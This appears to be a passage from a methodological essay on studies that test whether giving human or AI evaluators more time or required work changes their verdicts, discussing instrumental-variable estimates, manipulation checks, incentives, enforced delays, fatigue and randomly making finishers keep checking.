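Real readers stop at many different points, whereas we have so far assumed that each one either uses the extra time or doesn't. In this case, Angrist and Imbens showed in 1995, dividing the difference in verdicts by the difference in average minutes gives a weighted average of the effects of individual minutes. Each minute's weight is proportional to the share of readers who get through it only because of the larger budget.

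Suppose that with a 60-minute limit, 60% of readers stop at minute 12, 30% at minute 25 and 10% at minute 60. With a 15-minute limit, the first group still stops at minute 12 and the rest stop at minute 15. The longer limit adds 7.5 minutes of reading on average and raises detection by 9.8 points, or 1.3 points per extra minute.

| Minutes | Readers who get through them because of the longer limit | Weight in the average | Gain per minute |
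|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 25 | 40% | 53% | 1.9 points |
| 25 to 60 | 10% | 47% | 0.7 points |

Few readers continue past minute 25, so the 35 minutes after it get less total weight than the ten minutes before it. If the team multiplied the ratio of 1.3 points per minute by 45 minutes, it would predict that the full extra time raises detection by 59 points. The true gain is 42, because later minutes are less productive than earlier ones. The ratio is therefore unreliable for amounts of reading that few people did.

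Researchers can estimate the weights from the log if nobody reads less under the larger budget. For each minute, they subtract the share of the 15-minute group still reading from the share of the 60-minute group still reading. A plot of this difference shows which minutes the study provides evidence about.

### When the budget affects verdicts without extra reading

Researchers disagree about how far to trust the ratio. In *On the Statistical Analysis of Experiments With Manipulation Checks* (2025), Mathur considers experiments on an internal state that researchers can't assign directly. The intention-to-treat effect is typically a biased estimate of that state's effect, and it can be too large or too small. Mathur therefore objects to treating it as a cautious estimate without discussing the assumptions. She recommends also reporting the instrumental-variable estimate, because it addresses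 the question of interest under somewhat weaker assumptions.

Mathur's example is *ego depletion*, the idea that using self-control leaves people with less of it for the next task. A multi-site replication found no effect, but critics objected that its manipulation had only partly worked. Mathur's instrumental-variable analysis accounted for this and supported the null result.

Aronow and colleagues are more doubtful, because the method relies on the exclusion restriction. People who fail a manipulation check may still respond to the treatment in some other way. Researchers can't verify from the results that this hasn't happened, and generally can't rule it out by design.

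This is a serious worry in an effort-escalation study, because a generous limit can itself make readers suspicious. Suppose suspicion makes an extra 3 in every 100 readers reject the report without reading further. In the 10% example, the difference between the groups rises from 4.2 to 7.2 points, and the ratio rises from 42 to 72. Because the method attributes the whole difference to the 10% who read longer, a 3-point error in the difference becomes a 30-point error in the ratio, whereas with full uptake it would stay at 3 points.

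The error can also hide an effect. Some readers may find a generous limit reassuring and become more lenient. If leniency lowers the rejection rate by 4.2 points, the groups will have the same rejection rate, and the ratio will be zero even though the hour of reading makes a 42-point difference to those who used it.

Mathur agrees with Aronow and colleagues on most of the statistics, since Mathur's recommendation applies only under the assumptions that Aronow and colleagues doubt. For time limits, their doubts seem justified when uptake is low, because even a small effect of the announcement can then dominate the estimate. When most readers use the extra time, the ratio is a reasonable estimate, but it will be close to the intention-to-treat effect anyway.

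Agreement between instrumental-variable and intention-to-treat estimates is weak evidence that the exclusion restriction holds. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) reports an experiment on how people react to political messages from an AI system or a human. Between 54% and 98% of participants, depending on the condition and country, correctly identified the kind of message they had been assigned. The two sets of estimates agreed in statistical significance and overall pattern. However, dividing a difference by the uptake keeps its sign and barely changes its p-value, so the estimates would usually agree even if the exclusion restriction were false. For the same reason, Mathur's analysis was unlikely to turn a null result into a significant one. The width of the new interval is more informative, because it shows how large an effect of depletion the replication could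 have missed.

### Allowing for an effect on people who read no longer

Researchers don't have to assume that the budget has no effect on non-users. Hazlett, McMurry and Shinkre (2025), in *Post-treatment problems*, calculate what the effect among users would be for a range of possible effects on everyone else:

Effect among users = (intention-to-treat effect − effect on non-users × share of non-users) / share of users

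In the 10% example, if announcing the hour changes the rejection rate among non-users by at most 2 points in either direction, the effect among users is between 24 and 60 points, before allowing for chance. If the announcement raises the rate among non-users by 4.7 points, the effect among users is zero. The team can then judge whether suspicion could plausibly raise the rate among non-users by that much.

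Hazlett and colleagues apply this to a community policing programme in Monrovia, Liberia, where researchers had randomly assigned 45 of 93 communities to the programme. Residents of the 45 communities reported 0.23 fewer incidents of mob violence on average, but many communities had carried out only part of the programme. If the programme had no effect in communities without a recognised local watch group, it prevented 0.59 incidents in communities with one.

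The method also partly tests the assumption that the programme had no effect where no watch group took hold. Without assuming anything about those communities, Hazlett and colleagues estimate that the effect in communities where a group did take hold lies between −0.438 and 0.397. The figure of −0.59 is outside this range. Taken at face value, the results contradict the assumption, though with 93 communities in the study, sampling error could explain the conflict.

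A team can also measure the effect of the announcement directly by telling a third group of readers that they have an hour, then unexpectedly asking for their verdicts at minute 15. If this group rejects the report more often than readers who expected 15 minutes, extra reading time can't be the reason. Readers who expect an hour might read more slowly at first, though, so the comparison also picks up differences in pace. The team should explain the deception afterwards.

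### When the record of effort is wrong

The ratio also depends on an accurate measure of uptake. If 10% of readers actually stay past minute 15 but the log shows 20%, because some left the page open while they were away, the ratio falls from 42 to 21 points. A check that misses real users makes the ratio too high.

Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks*, reanalysed an experiment in which 2,454 people were asked to read ten tips on spotting false news and then answered three questions about them. The original analysis counted people as having taken in the tips only if they got all three right at the first attempt, which 65.6% did. Allowing for mistakes and lucky guesses, Nakamura and Imai estimated that 83.6% had taken in the tips. If that estimate is right, the original ratio was about 27% too large because the share it was divided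 by was too small.

The method needs three separate checks. People who took in the treatment must be more likely to pass each one, and the errors in the checks must be unrelated. Researchers can then use the pattern of agreement between the checks to estimate how many people took in the treatment, even though no check is perfect. For the ten-page report, the team could combine the reading log, a comprehension probe and a planted error. A second log-based measure would be a poor choice because someone who reads a printed copy would fail both log checks for the same reason.

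The method allows the budget to affect users in ways other than extra reading, but it still assumes that the budget has no average effect on people who wouldn't use it. Readers who become suspicious and leave at minute 12 violate that assumption, so the method doesn't solve the problem of suspicion. In Nakamura and Imai's simulations, when the exclusion restriction was false, the usual ratio stayed badly biased even with almost perfect checks, so better measurement alone doesn't remove the bias.

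### What to report before claiming convergence

Before claiming that verdicts have converged, a study should report uptake at each budget increase, the share of evaluators who reached each limit, and the range of actual effort the claim covers. The table reports these for the 10% example, with a 5-minute group added.

| Budget | Average reading time | Extra reading per extra minute granted | Readers who reached the limit | Found the defect |
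|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 5.0 minutes | – | 100% | 22% |
| 15 minutes | 12.3 minutes | 0.73 minutes | 10% | 46% |
| 60 minutes | 16.8 minutes | 0.10 minutes | 10% | 50% |

When the time budget rose from 5 to 15 minutes, readers used most of the extra time and found the defect much more often, so verdicts were still changing. When it rose from 15 to 60 minutes, verdicts changed little, but reading time also changed little for nine in ten readers. The team can't claim that verdicts converge at any amount of reading, because they hadn't settled by minute 12 and too few people read for longer to show whether they settled later.

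Nobody in the 60-minute group stopped between minutes 12 and 60, so the group's average of 16.8 minutes could also mislead by suggesting that the study covers about 17 minutes of reading. In addition to the average, the report should give the share of readers still at work at several points, such as minutes 10, 15, 30 and 60.

The report should also include an equivalence test, with a margin stated for the effect among readers who used the extra time as well as for the difference between groups. If the interval for the effect among those readers is too wide to meet its margin, the team can still publish the narrower finding that raising the limit from 15 minutes to 60 changed the rejection rate by less than 10 percentage points when one reader in ten used the extra time.

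## Getting evaluators to use the budget

If nine in ten readers leave by minute 12, a larger sample won't solve the problem for the team with the ten-page report. The team needs a larger share of readers to stay, but anything it does to keep them also changes what the study measures.

An effort-escalation study can ask what evaluators conclude when they are allowed more time, search or AI assistance, or what they would conclude if they actually used it. The manager is asking the first question, but a claim of convergence is about the second. If the team pays readers a bonus to stay, it can no longer tell the manager what her unpaid readers would do, but it may learn much more about what readers can find in an hour of reading.

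### Waiting, explaining, earning and training

*How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?* (Isler and Yilmaz, 2022) compared ways of making people think more carefully. The researchers randomly assigned 3,667 online participants to 18 conditions and gave them five questions with tempting wrong answers. In one question, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 pence, but the tempting answer is 10 pence.

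The table shows seven of the conditions meant to encourage reflection. The averages are calculated from the published distribution of scores, and the effects are in standard deviations, compared with two control groups combined.

| What participants did | Average correct out of 5 | Effect | Median time on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing special (controls) | 2.2 | – | 93 and 87 seconds |
| Waited at least 10 seconds per question | 2.2 | −0.01 | 100 seconds |
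| Waited at least 20 seconds per question | 2.3 | 0.02 | 139 seconds |
| Read instructions to rely on reason | 2.3 | 0.01 | 105 seconds |
| Earned £0.20 per correct answer | 2.5 | 0.18 | 105 seconds |
| Explained each answer in writing | 2.5 | 0.19 | 389 seconds |
| Had a short training | 2.7 | 0.31 | 113 seconds |
| Had a long training | 3.2 | 0.58 | 127 seconds |

The 20-second delay would pass a manipulation check based on time, because people who had to wait spent about 50% longer on the test than the first control group. But their scores didn't improve. People who'd had the long training spent less time on the test than those who had to wait, and got almost one more question right. Without that result, a researcher might conclude that more thought doesn't help with such questions.

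In the training, participants answered three questions that illustrate common biases and learned the right answers. The long version also explained the biases and had participants write four sentences about what they had learned, which added nearly six minutes to the session. The test used questions with similar traps, so the training would probably help less with finding a wrong figure in a report. Training also gives people skill, besides making them try harder. A team that uses it should train the readers at every budget, or it will confuse the effect of training with the effect of time.

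The evidence for payment and written explanations is weaker. Their p-values were 0.037 and 0.030, which are not very convincing when researchers test eight techniques at once. Explanations also have support from an earlier experiment, in which Isler, Yilmaz and a colleague gave 1,748 people a similar four-question test. People who explained their answers scored 0.47 standard deviations higher than those who had no extra task. The difference was 0.52 for people who had the long training and 0.54 for those who did both. But other researchers have found that explanations make no difference, or even make decisions worse.

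The earlier experiment also asked one group to think for at least 20 seconds before each answer. This had almost no effect (0.05), which may have been because 44.7% of the group answered at least one question too soon. But the delay didn't help in the later experiment either, where the software blocked early answers.

### A delay of one minute

A longer delay may work better. Bilancini, Boncinelli and Celadin (2024), in *Manipulating response times in the cognitive reflection test*, gave 598 people six questions of the same kind. The paper's regression implies that the group with no time constraint got about 43% of the questions right, the group that had to answer within 30 seconds got about 36%, and the group that couldn't answer for the first 60 seconds got about 49%.

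The evidence for the researchers' conclusion that delay promotes deliberation is weaker than it first looks. The p-value for the delay is 0.003 if each answer counts as a separate observation, but six answers from one person aren't independent. When the researchers compared people's total scores, the p-value was 0.060. The delay seemed to help men and not women, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

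The two sets of results conflict less than their conclusions do. Isler and Yilmaz's first control group took about 19 seconds per question with no imposed delay, so a 10-second wait would have delayed few people and a 20-second wait would have delayed many only briefly. A one-minute wait probably gives most people time to reconsider. The estimates are also imprecise. The one-minute delay raised scores by roughly 0.2 standard deviations, with a margin of error about as large, so a true effect of 0.1 would be compatible with both experiments. The experiments also used different questions, and Bilancini and colleagues didn't pay for correct answers or for following instructions.

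Both experiments found that hurrying people lowers their scores. In Isler and Yilmaz's, people with a 5-second limit scored 0.48 standard deviations below those with a 20-second delay, almost entirely because the limit hurt their scores. Similarly, if an effort-escalation study finds a gap between evaluators given 5 minutes and those given 60, it may show only that 5 minutes is too short, not that evaluators benefited from having as long as 60.

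### Minimum times and required work

If the team keeps the submit button inactive for an hour, elapsed time can't serve as a manipulation check, because every reader will have spent the hour whether or not they used it. The team would need to measure active time, page views or records of checks instead. A minimum time can also make readers suspect that the report hides an error that takes an hour to find.

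Requiring a specific task is usually better than requiring a minimum time. The team could ask readers to look up each of the 12 cited trials and enter its number of patients. The team can check these entries, and readers can't meet the requirement by leaving the page open. However, the result then applies to readers who did this particular task, and they may have neglected the report's calculations to do it.

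A minimum word count is a weak requirement. *PlaylistEval* (2026), a test of AI judges of video, required workers to write at least 20 words about their choice between two answers before submitting it. The reader who praised the reminder-letter report without checking anything wrote 82 words, which would have easily met that minimum.

### Releasing the material in stages

The team could also release the report in parts and ask for a verdict after each one. Readers would have to open every part, and the team would see when their verdicts changed. However, readers couldn't compare the summary on page 1 with page 8 until page 8 was released. They might also infer that a late section matters because the team held it back, or stick to an early verdict to stay consistent.

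A rushed first answer can also make extra time look more useful than it is. In Isler and Yilmaz's experiment, two groups answered each question under a 5-second limit, then had at least 10 seconds to reconsider. In both groups, second answers were better than first answers by 0.51 standard deviations, but no better than the answers of people who had answered once without a limit. A staged study therefore needs a comparison group that gets all the material at once and gives a single verdict.

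One of those two groups also had to explain its second answers. Explanations had helped people who answered only once, but they didn't help here (an effect of 0.01 relative to the controls). Perhaps people used the explanation to defend their first answer. The difference between these two results is only just statistically significant, so it is a reason for caution but not an established effect.

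### Paying for accuracy

Larger payments make people take longer. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2021) raised the stakes 100-fold, to more than a month's income. The 1,236 participants, college students in Nairobi, worked on four kinds of problem that people often get wrong. Very high stakes increased response times by 40%, but performance improved only slightly or not at all.

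Unused time therefore can't explain the flat result that Enke and colleagues found. Participants often settled on a wrong answer, and most of them probably needed a better method, which the extra time didn't give them.

Jain and colleagues found something similar when they offered some of their fact-checkers a bonus equal to their hourly pay for rating at least six sentences and getting at least 80% right. These raters slowed down, but unassisted accuracy rose only from 67.3% to 68.9%, which could easily be chance. The bonus also didn't stop raters from relying too much on an AI assistant that showed its reasoning and judgements.

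On sentences the AI had judged wrongly, unassisted accuracy rose from about 61% to 67% with the bonus. The researchers suggest that the bonus helped with harder sentences. They may be right, but the p-value was 0.049, and the other figures imply that accuracy on the remaining sentences fell by about one percentage point. The 80% threshold may also have weakened the incentive, since a rater who expects to get two-thirds right has little reason to try for the bonus.

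A bonus can distort verdicts as well as effort. If the team pays by the minute, readers will leave the page open without reading. If it pays for each error found, they will report trivial ones. Paying for correct verdicts avoids both problems but requires reports with known answers. The team can mix these reports in with the others, unmarked, and base the bonus only on verdicts about them. It should announce the bonus only after readers have signed up, so that the bonus doesn't change who takes part.

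### Reminders and prompts to continue

An evaluator who has forgotten the time limit may stay longer if the software shows how much time is left. The clearest evidence comes from AI agents. A budget tracker made search agents more accurate, but in another experiment a running countdown did no better than a neutral line of text. A study of human evaluators should also show a comparison group a neutral message, such as "Your work has been saved".

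A message meant to inform, such as "You have 46 minutes left", can sound like a reproach if it appears when the reader clicks "submit". A countdown that is always visible may hurry people who have plenty of time.

Prompts to continue are more forceful, but they can backfire if they appear only after some verdicts. If readers see "Are you sure?" when they accept a report but not when they reject it, they will soon learn which answer ends the task. The prompt should appear after both acceptances and rejections. A specific prompt, such as "You haven't opened pages 8 to 10", is more useful than a general one, but it gives away the error's location if the only error is on page 8.

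General appeals to think carefully may change only what people say about their effort. In Isler and Yilmaz's experiment, people instructed to rely on reason rated their own reliance on it 0.93 standard deviations higher than controls did, but they scored no better. If the researchers had used self-reports as their manipulation check, they would have judged one of their least effective techniques to be the most effective.

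### Fatigue and dropout

If the team persuades its readers to spend an hour on each report instead of 14 minutes, six reports will take six hours instead of 84 minutes. Readers may then do worse on the last report than they would have with the smaller budget.

In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 32 professional annotators each judged 100 items and explained their reasoning afterwards. The explanations took so much mental effort that the researchers let annotators pause after every batch of ten. Another precaution is to plot time per item in the order evaluators worked, as in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*. Evaluators should also get the items in random order, and the team can compare verdicts on the first item alone, before anyone is tired.

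Demanding tasks also make more people drop out. In Isler and Yilmaz's control group without an extra task, 1 of 203 people failed to finish. So did 12 of the 221 who had to explain every answer, and 96 of the 297 who had to write eight sentences about a time when careful reasoning had helped them. The people who stay may be more patient or more interested, which would bring back the bias from dropping evaluators who didn't use their budget.

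When 32% of the assigned readers drop out, the comparison loses most of its value. If 40% of those who stay reject the report, the rejection rate among everyone assigned could be anywhere from 27% to 59%, because the dropouts' verdicts are unknown. The team can narrow this range by asking readers for a provisional verdict before the demanding part begins, though they may then feel bound by it.

### Making some finishers continue

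None of these techniques directly answers the objection that evaluators stop early because they have finished. To test it, the team can take evaluators who consider themselves finished and make a random selection of them continue:

1. Each reader works as usual and submits a verdict, which the software records with the time spent.
2. The software then randomly assigns these finishers to one of two groups.
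3. One group has to do further checks and give a verdict again. The other only restates its verdict.
4. The team compares how many verdicts changed in each group, and in which direction.

If the readers had finished, further checking should change no more verdicts than restating them does. Suppose instead that the report has the defect that takes 20 minutes to find on average, and that 200 readers stopped at minute 12 and accepted it. The team makes 100 of them check for another 20 minutes, and 63 find the defect. The other 100 only restate their verdicts, and 6 switch to rejection. If the 37 who checked again without finding the defect also switch at a 6% rate, about 65 readers in the first group change their verdicts, compared with 6 in the second.

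The difference is 59 points, with a margin of error of about 10. The team would need about 400 readers to get 200 who stop early and accept the report. In the earlier example, where only 10% of readers used their full budget, estimating the effect among users with the same precision took about 19,100 readers per group. The new estimate applies to a different group, the readers who stopped early, but the objection is about that group.

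The group that restates its verdict is essential as a comparison because people change their minds for many reasons. In *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, physicians who received diagnostic suggestions changed their initial diagnosis 50% of the time, compared with 46.9% for those who received none, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Without the second group, the first group's changes might have been credited to the suggestions.

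It also matters whether evaluators change their verdicts in the right direction. In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, students had to think of alternatives to their first diagnosis. They kept that diagnosis in 83% of cases, and when they changed it, they were as likely to abandon a right answer as a wrong one. Average accuracy can therefore stay flat while one verdict in six changes. Students who had to list more alternatives were able to come up with accurate ones but corrected no more of their mistakes, so the extra work had little effect on their verdicts.

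Telling readers to continue can make them suspect an error. The team can reduce this suspicion by telling both groups that the software chose them at random, regardless of their verdict. It should also include some reports known to be sound. If further checking makes many readers reject those too, suspicion or fatigue probably explains part of the effect on the defective report.

Readers who know they may be asked to continue could save their effort for later, so it is safest to ask only once, after the last report. The checks should leave verifiable evidence, and the team should compare everyone it assigned, including those who refuse to continue. Some readers may also defend their first verdict against new evidence. The team can find out how often this happens by giving new readers the first readers' notes without their verdicts.

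The test is easier to run on a language model. Researchers can save the model's transcript at the point where it gives a verdict, then have one copy restate the verdict and another continue checking. Both copies have done the same work up to then, but researchers still need to run each continuation several times.

### Matching the technique to the question

To learn what evaluators conclude when they are allowed a larger budget, a study should give them the conditions they will have in practice. For the manager, that means a higher limit with no bonus, minimum or prompt. If she is willing to add a reminder to her own software, the study should include it, and its results will then apply to an hour with a reminder.

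To learn what evaluators would conclude if they did more work, the team should require checks that it can verify, preferably from a random selection of those who have finished. An accuracy bonus can help if records show that people checked more, but many may still stop early. A one-minute delay may help with short puzzles, but nothing suggests that an hour's wait would make people check a report.

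One study can measure both the effect of offering evaluators more time and the effect of requiring more work, if it tests the offer first. The team assigns limits of 15 and 60 minutes, collects verdicts without mentioning any further work, and then makes some of the evaluators who have finished continue. Suppose the first verdicts are nearly the same under both limits, but further checking overturns most of the acceptances. The manager would then gain little by offering her readers an hour, but a good deal by making them do another 20 minutes of specific checks.
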